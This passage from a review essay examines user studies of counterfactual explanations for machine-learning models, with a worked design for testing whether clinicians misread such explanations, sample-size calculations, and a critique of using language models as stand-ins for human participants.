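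Across all 85, only the trust score was significantly correlated with the average rating (r = 0.31), accounting for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The trust score compares how far the altered input is from past cases with the same predicted outcome with how far it is from cases with other outcomes. The other six measures, including proximity and sparsity, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

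The overall figures partly hide opposite patterns. For mushrooms, ratings went down as the number and size of the changes went up (correlations of −0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, people seemed to prefer explanations that covered more of the features important to the model. For heart disease, there was no clear pattern. (The paper describes a scale on which 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no", and doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers forgot to, these preferences would be the other way round, but the measures would be no better at predicting ratings.)

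Combining the measures barely helped. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations in several kinds of statistical model, and on average the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean rating. However, with only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. Its results rule out a measure that could replace users, but a measure could still be modestly informative. The participants were also not heart specialists, who might care about different things.

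Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, had people choose between two counterfactuals rather than rate them. In a pilot study, 20 crowd-workers imagined that a lender had rejected them and picked the more acceptable of two ways to get the loan. They chose the option with better proximity in 63.81% of cases.

The researchers used only pairs on which two measures disagreed. One option was closer by ordinary proximity, and the other was closer by a version that gives more weight to features that are hard to change, using weights the researchers had guessed. The 63.81% therefore shows that ordinary proximity predicted the favorite better than the researchers' weights did, not how often it would pick the favorite from a typical set of counterfactuals.

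The main study had 41 participants, recruited largely through a university and personal contacts, who were each interviewed twice. In the first interview, they made 25 such choices, which the researchers used to estimate each person's weights. In the second, they chose between an option with better ordinary proximity and one that suited their own weights, and picked the one that suited their weights 80.2% of the time. People thus preferred the option with better proximity in about 64% of one set of pairs and 20% of another, depending on the alternative offered.

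People also had limits. One would not consider any plan that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Choudhury and colleagues built a model that discards options beyond a person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the smallest weighted distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84.37%), so the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 95%. The researchers also designed the model using the same interviews, and acknowledge that it may fit them too closely. The 80.2% is firmer evidence that personal priorities matter, because it comes from about 600 choices and the weights came from a separate session.

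### Counterfactuals made by people

Delaney and colleagues asked 47 computer science students to make counterfactuals themselves. Of these, 42 worked on 50 images of handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. They learned, for example, that the network had classified a 5 as a 3, and edited the image to help the network classify it correctly. Half of these students were told to change the images as little as possible. The other five students edited rough drawings of things like helicopters and pizzas.

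The students made larger changes to the digits than three of the four programs did, even when trying to change as little as possible. The students' digits also looked more like typical examples of the right number. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the programs altered a few pixels in ways nobody would notice.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical examples, but the students never chose between explanations. They were trying to fix an error without knowing how large a change the network needed, so it was sensible to draw an unmistakable 5. The researchers also averaged all the students' versions of each image before comparing them with the programs' versions, and an average of 42 drawings is likely to look more typical than most of them.

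A neatly redrawn 5 mainly shows what a 5 looks like, even if people prefer such images. To convey the network's sensitivity, a designer would want a smaller change, which shows how little it takes to alter the network's answer. The clinicians who judged altered heartbeats by their medical plausibility faced much the same conflict.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

None of these comparisons tested whether people understood the counterfactuals. Liedeker and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation was understandable, but the answers correlated with the other four ratings, so they may largely reflect a general impression of the explanation.

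Domnich and colleagues analyzed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people, ten of whom they excluded for careless or inconsistent answers. Ratings of understandability varied fairly independently of ratings of the other qualities. But participants had rated whether they understood the phrasing, a question intended mainly to catch people with poor English. A judge could therefore give a high rating while wrongly thinking that the defendant really has one conviction fewer.

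The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether someone could make the suggested changes) and trust (the belief that those changes would bring about the desired outcome). These are good reasons to like a counterfactual meant as recourse. But if the designer meant only to describe the model, a reader who mistakes the counterfactual for advice may be more satisfied than one who reads it correctly.

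People with a medical background gave a different pattern of ratings from other participants (p = .016), as did people with experience of machine learning (p = .030). Domnich and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts are more demanding. But they tested six characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The test also doesn't show which group was more demanding.

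Studies that measured both liking and understanding have found that counterfactuals can improve either one without reliably improving the other. In van der Waa and colleagues' diabetes experiment, counterfactuals increased people's satisfaction and trust but did not improve their predictions. Domnich and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions of a model but did not reliably increase their trust in it.

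A designer who chooses the counterfactuals that users like most could therefore make misreadings more likely. For example, the clinician who wanted a counterfactual about a blood test instead of the patient's age might have been happier with one that hid the tool's dependence on age.

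## How to test whether experts read an explanation as meant

No study seems to have compared what experts concluded from a counterfactual with a written record of what its designers meant. A hospital could make this comparison by combining methods that earlier researchers used separately. Suppose it runs a model like the one in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, which flags the 5% of ward patients most likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model has flagged a woman with a breathing rate of 28 and a systolic blood pressure of 95. Her clinician reads this counterfactual: "With a breathing rate of 18 and a blood pressure of 120, the model would not have flagged this patient."

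### The answer key

Before any clinician sees the explanation, its designers write statements about it and mark each one as true, false or not settled by the explanation.

| Statement | Intended answer | Misreading it would detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With both of these values and every other input the same, the model would not have flagged her | True | Missing the basic meaning |
| Her latest recorded breathing rate is 18 | False | Taking the change as real |
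| Her breathing rate affected the output more than her lactate did | Not settled | Taking the named features as the most important |
| Slowing her breathing to 18 would make her less likely to die | Not settled | Taking the sentence as a claim about causes |
| The model was right to flag her | Not settled | Taking the sentence as evidence for the prediction |
| A breathing rate of 18 would not have been enough by itself | Designers may disagree | Depends on what they meant |

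The last statement is meant to test the designers. One designer might mark it true, because the program looks for the fewest changes and would have returned a single change if one had worked. Another might mark it "not settled", because a search can miss the best answer and the clinician can't see how thorough it was.

Several designers should therefore answer the questions separately, looking at the same screen as the clinicians. Xuan and colleagues consulted one expert in explainable AI and piloted their questions on 12 researchers, which helps make questions clear but doesn't measure whether designers agree. If five designers picked among the three answers at random, at least four would agree on about 14% of statements, and all five on about 1%. It seems reasonable to score clinicians only on statements where all five agree. At least two of the five should come from outside the team, since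 colleagues tend to share assumptions. Where the designers disagree, a clinician who picks any of their answers hasn't misread the explanation, and the explanation needs rewriting.

Clinicians mark each statement "true", "false" or "cannot tell from the explanation". They also need an "I don't understand the statement" button. Otherwise, confused clinicians who choose "cannot tell" will be counted as recognizing the explanation's limits.

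### Presenting the cases

The judges' screen described hypothetical edits in the present tense, for instance that a prior sentence to incarceration "changes from Yes → No". It then asked for a decision "given this additional information". Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have contributed to the judges' confusion. A hospital could avoid such hints:

| Suggests that the patient has changed | More neutral |
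| --- | --- |
| Breathing rate changes from 28 to 18 | Her breathing rate is 28. If it had been 18 and her blood pressure 120, the model would not have flagged her |
| New output: not flagged | Model's output: flagged |
| Given this additional information, what would you do now? | What would you do for this patient? |

Everyone should get neutral questions. The hospital wants to test the explanation itself, so if its current display has an arrow from 28 to 18, one group should see the arrow and another should see the clearer sentence.

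Asking for a decision twice is harder to avoid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. To measure this, researchers need her own answer first. But a request for a second decision may be what made the judges think that the facts had changed. Researchers can instead show the model's output and the explanation together after the first answer, so that the new output gives the clinician an obvious reason to reconsider. A comparison group that sees only the output also answers twice, so any effect of repeating the question should appear in both groups.

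For each patient, the clinician would go through these steps:

1. Read the record and decide whether to call the rapid-response team, the specialists who attend patients in danger.
2. See the model's output, with or without the counterfactual, and decide again.
3. Estimate the patient's chance of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours.
4. Predict whether the model would flag her with certain altered values.
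5. For a few of the patients, mark the statements in the answer key.

Step 3 measures what a clinician believes about the patient, and step 4 measures what she believes about the model. A clinician who thinks the breathing rate is 18 may lower her estimate in step 3 and still predict the model's output perfectly in step 4. To measure beliefs about causes, the hospital can ask clinicians whether patients who breathe more slowly tend to do better, and then whether slowing this patient's breathing would help her, a distinction taken from Tešić and Hahn. Tešić and Hahn also asked people how confident they were in their expectations, to tell whether they had changed their beliefs or only become more confident in them.

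The statements come last because they reveal what is being tested. A clinician who has to say whether the breathing rate is 18 will probably read the next patient's explanation more carefully, so her answers about the first patient matter most. The statements should also follow a real decision, because the judges did well on practice questions but misread the explanations when they had a defendant to consider. A few clinicians should think aloud in separate sessions, to catch any mistakes the statements don't cover.

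### What to compare the explanation with

Some clinicians will judge the statements by their medical knowledge instead of the counterfactual. The group that sees only the output shows how clinicians answer without the counterfactual. If 70% of clinicians who see the counterfactual say that breathing rate mattered more than lactate, and 50% of those who don't see it say the same, the counterfactual raised the share by about 20 percentage points.

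Comparing a counterfactual with no explanation may be too easy a test of trust and satisfaction. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation will please people more than none. They taught chess tactics to online workers and gave some of them "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add nothing, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A test in a hospital could use "The model flagged this patient because her measurements indicated a high risk." If clinicians trust the model as much after this explanation as after the counterfactual, the counterfactual's content isn't the reason they trust it.

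To test whether clinicians react to the counterfactual or just to the mention of breathing rate and blood pressure, researchers can compare it with a sentence that lists both measurements among the model's inputs. An empty sentence is a weaker comparison because it doesn't draw attention to either measurement. Each extra group needs about 40 more clinicians, so few hospitals could run both comparisons.

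### Right and wrong outputs

The therapists' results showed that an explanation can help when the AI is usually wrong and do harm when it is usually right. The test cases should therefore include about the same share of errors as clinicians would see on the ward. That share can be surprisingly high when the event is rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate within a day, and that the model flags 50 patients, including 12 of those 20. The other 38 flags (76%) are false alarms, even though the model flagged most of the patients who deteriorated. Of the 950 patients it doesn't flag, only 8 deteriorate.

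If each clinician sees 12 flagged patients drawn at random from past records, about 9 will be false alarms. The explanations, however, should all be true of the model. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* instead paired accurate predictions with explanations that varied in correctness. That is a good way to study how clinicians react to a faulty explanation, but a clinician who draws a false conclusion from a false explanation hasn't necessarily misread it.

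Guo and colleagues' method also separates two kinds of error. A clinician can follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about as often as she should but for the wrong patients. In the invented example below, there are 100 cases in which the model flagged a patient whom the clinician would have left alone, and the model was right in 20 of them.

| | Output only | Output and counterfactual |
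| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags followed | 20 | 10 |
| Right decisions | 68 | 86 |
| Best possible with that many flags followed | 100 | 90 |
| Lost by following too many or too few | 0 | 10 |
| Lost by following the wrong ones | 32 | 4 |

The clinicians who saw only the output followed the right number of flags, but chose them no better than chance. They would have made more right decisions, 80 in all, by ignoring the model. Those who saw the counterfactual followed too few flags but still did much better, because they usually followed the right ones. If the researchers had reported only how often clinicians followed the model, they would have concluded that the explanation did harm.

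(The table assumes that a perfect clinician could get every case right. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is the best that anyone could do with the information available, which is usually lower. The table also counts a missed deterioration and an unnecessary call as equally bad. A hospital would give the missed deterioration more weight, which their method allows.)

### How many experts

Small samples can establish more than people often assume, as long as the result is extreme. All eight judges misread the counterfactuals. If the true misreading rate were p, the chance of eight misreadings in a row would be p⁸, which is below 5% unless p is at least

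0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

So with 95% confidence (one-sided), the rate is above about 69%. This bound holds only if these judges resemble the ones we want to know about and misread independently of each other. The researchers recruited some judges through other participants, and all eight saw much the same display, so the bound is weak evidence of how judges elsewhere would read the explanation, or how judges would read a better screen.

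By the same arithmetic, a small pilot that finds no misreadings provides little reassurance. If a hospital tests its explanation on eight clinicians and none misreads it, the true misreading rate could still be as high as 31%.

Comparing two groups takes more people. Suppose 60% of clinicians misread the current display and the hospital hopes that the clearer sentence will halve this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

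(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 40

If the clearer sentence only reduced misreadings to 45%, the study would need about 170 per group.

Even 80 clinicians would be a large sample. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* describes its study as one of the largest of its kind, and 39 of the 62 nurses and physicians who started the survey finished it. They took 48 minutes on average and each received a $50 gift card. At the same completion rate, a hospital that wanted 80 people to finish would need about 127 to start and $4,000 in gift cards.

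Giving each participant more cases can't fully make up for having too few participants. Forty clinicians who each judge 12 patients make 480 decisions, but a cautious clinician will be cautious in all 12. If a tenth of the variation in decisions comes from such differences between clinicians, the 480 decisions give only about as much information as 230 independent ones.

Another way to reduce the number of clinicians needed is to show each one both displays, with different patients, so that each serves as their own comparison. This design could detect the drop from 60% to 30% with between 33 and 45 clinicians in total instead of 80, depending on how consistent people are. However, someone who realizes from the clearer sentence that the values are hypothetical will probably read the arrow correctly too, and the difference between the displays will disappear.

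Xuan and colleagues showed every participant four kinds of explanation, in random order, each with a new disease and a new patient. This stopped participants from piecing together how the model worked, and their scores did not rise during the survey. But clinicians who have seen a counterfactual still know what one is when they move on to the next patient. It is safer to give each clinician the same type of display throughout, and to reduce the number of clinicians needed by having each one judge both true and false alarms.

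### Laypeople and students

Laypeople can help find confusing statements and compare early drafts of the display. But their answers can't establish how often experts misread an explanation, because that may depend on medical knowledge and on what clinicians expect from a patient's record. Medical students are closer to the experts, but most have never had to decide whether to call the rapid-response team.

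Testing novices and experts side by side would show when one group can stand in for the other. *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo, 2022) proposes showing both groups the same counterfactuals and recording who finds them satisfactory.

| Who accepts the explanation | What Suffian and colleagues call it |
| --- | --- |
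| Both | Generalized |
| Only the expert | Specialized |
| Only the novice | Invalid |
| Neither | False |

Judging an explanation by whether experts accept it would measure their approval, not their understanding. Suffian and colleagues note that an expert's rejection could mean the model is wrong, but they would still label the explanation invalid and revise it. The revision could hide the fault the expert had noticed.

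Giving both groups the statements from the answer key would be more informative. If students and physicians are equally likely to think that the breathing rate has changed, hospitals could use students to improve that part of the display. If they differ on whether slower breathing would help, hospitals would need physicians for that question. With 40 people in each group, though, the study could easily miss a difference of 15 points, so finding no difference wouldn't show that students are good substitutes.

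### Language models as participants

Language models are much easier to get for a study than experts are. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a study from November, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five human experiments on explanations. The models accepted both images and text, and most prompts began by telling them to pretend to be a participant or user.

One of the five was the drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which people predicted best after counterfactuals, slightly worse after causal explanations and worst without either. Kenny and colleagues replaced the alcohol formula, which the models had probably learned in training, with an invented rule about five unnamed features. Each model was given five examples and answered 300 questions under each condition. For eight of the 14 models, the three conditions ranked in the same order as for humans,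 and for 13 the rank correlation with the human order was positive. Random rankings would give about two exact matches and seven positive correlations, so this is fairly impressive, although the results aren't independent because the models were trained on similar text.

In a test of recourse, the 14 models rated how willing they would be to carry out plans for getting a loan. All of them were less willing when the plan required larger changes, as people were in an earlier Japanese study. The correlations between smaller changes and greater willingness ranged from 0.15 to 0.76.

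Only one of the five experiments involved professionals. It had 70 healthcare workers improve a diabetes model with different dashboards, none of which used counterfactuals. Twelve of the 14 language models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero for only five. Kenny and colleagues suggest that small differences between the human averages made this ranking hard to reproduce.

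These results don't show that a model would misread a counterfactual as a clinician does. Kenny and colleagues compared rankings of averages, and they explain that a ranking can be correct despite large errors, provided the errors differ by less than the true values do. Suppose that 60% of clinicians misread the current display and 30% misread a clearer one, while a language model playing clinicians misreads them 10% and 5% of the time. The model ranks the displays correctly and meets this condition, because its errors of 50 and 25 points differ by 25, less than the 30-point gap between the human rates. But a hospital that relied on the model's 10% figure would keep the current display, even though most of its clinicians misread it.

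An average score also doesn't show which mistakes people made. Two groups can both get 60% of predictions right even if one thinks the patient's values have changed and the other ignores the explanation. Stronger models could be worse stand-ins for people, since they may avoid mistakes that people make. When Kenny and colleagues asked models to guess people's professions from short biographies, the models did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement. If a model told to play a judge did mistake a counterfactual for a fact, it might be repeating training data about the judges' study, which has been public since 2022.

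Using language models in place of people can also produce false positives. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Hullman and colleagues conclude that agreement between models and people in one setting can't justify replacing people in another when the aim is to confirm a hypothesis. They see more promise in using models for exploration, such as spotting before a study begins that participants may misunderstand the task.

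They also describe a way to combine the two, called statistical calibration. In a simple version, the hospital tests 40 clinicians and has a model predict each clinician's answer from details such as role and experience. If 45% of the clinicians misread the display and the model predicted 10%, its prediction was 35 points too low. The hospital then has the model predict the answers of 1,000 other staff and adds 35 points to the predicted misreading rate.

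This corrects the model's average error if the 40 clinicians are representative, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the model predicts which clinicians will misread the explanation. If it predicted 90% of individual answers correctly, the estimate could be as precise as one from about 90 clinicians. If its predictions were unrelated to their answers, the simple version would be less precise than using the clinicians' answers alone. Kenny and colleagues also don't expect models to replace user testing.

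### Several weeks of use

A clinician who sees counterfactuals every day may learn what they mean or may stop reading the note that explains them. To find out which, the hospital could test clinicians on their first day with the display and again after six weeks, using new patients and new statements.

Clinicians may learn from the tests, so some should take only the final test. If 50% of this group misread the display, compared with 25% of those who were also tested on the first day, the second group probably learned partly from the first test. Colleagues on a ward also explain things to each other, so it is better to assign the same display to everyone on a ward. This requires more clinicians, because those on the same ward will tend to answer alike.

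More people will drop out over six weeks than over 48 minutes. Even at the survey's completion rate, 64 clinicians would have to start for 40 to finish. The tests should use past patients' cases, so that nobody's treatment depends on a misreading that the researchers have noticed but not yet corrected. Computer logs could show how often clinicians open the explanation.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a gap

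If researchers test 12 independent statements at the 5% level, they have a 46% chance of at least one false sign of misreading, and comparing several groups raises that chance. They should therefore choose one or two main statements beforehand, and publish the answer key, scoring rules and planned analysis before they recruit anyone.

They also need to say how large a gap matters. For the belief that the patient's values have changed, the hospital might tolerate a rate of at most 10%. With 40 clinicians and one-sided 95% confidence, the possible results are:

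| Clinicians who say the breathing rate is 18 | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| None | The rate is below 10% |
| 1 to 7 | Undecided |
| 8 or more | The rate is above 10% |

The range in the middle row is uncomfortably wide, and researchers will be tempted to report three misreadings out of 40 as a success. If the hospital could accept a misreading rate of up to 15%, two or fewer misreadings out of 40 would be enough to show that the rate is below that limit. The hospital has to choose the limit before it sees the answers.

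For statements that the explanation doesn't settle, the gap should be measured as the difference from the group that saw only the output. Scoring should also distinguish mistakes from caution. A clinician who answers "cannot tell" to a statement that the explanation does settle has missed what it shows, but she hasn't formed a false belief about her patient.
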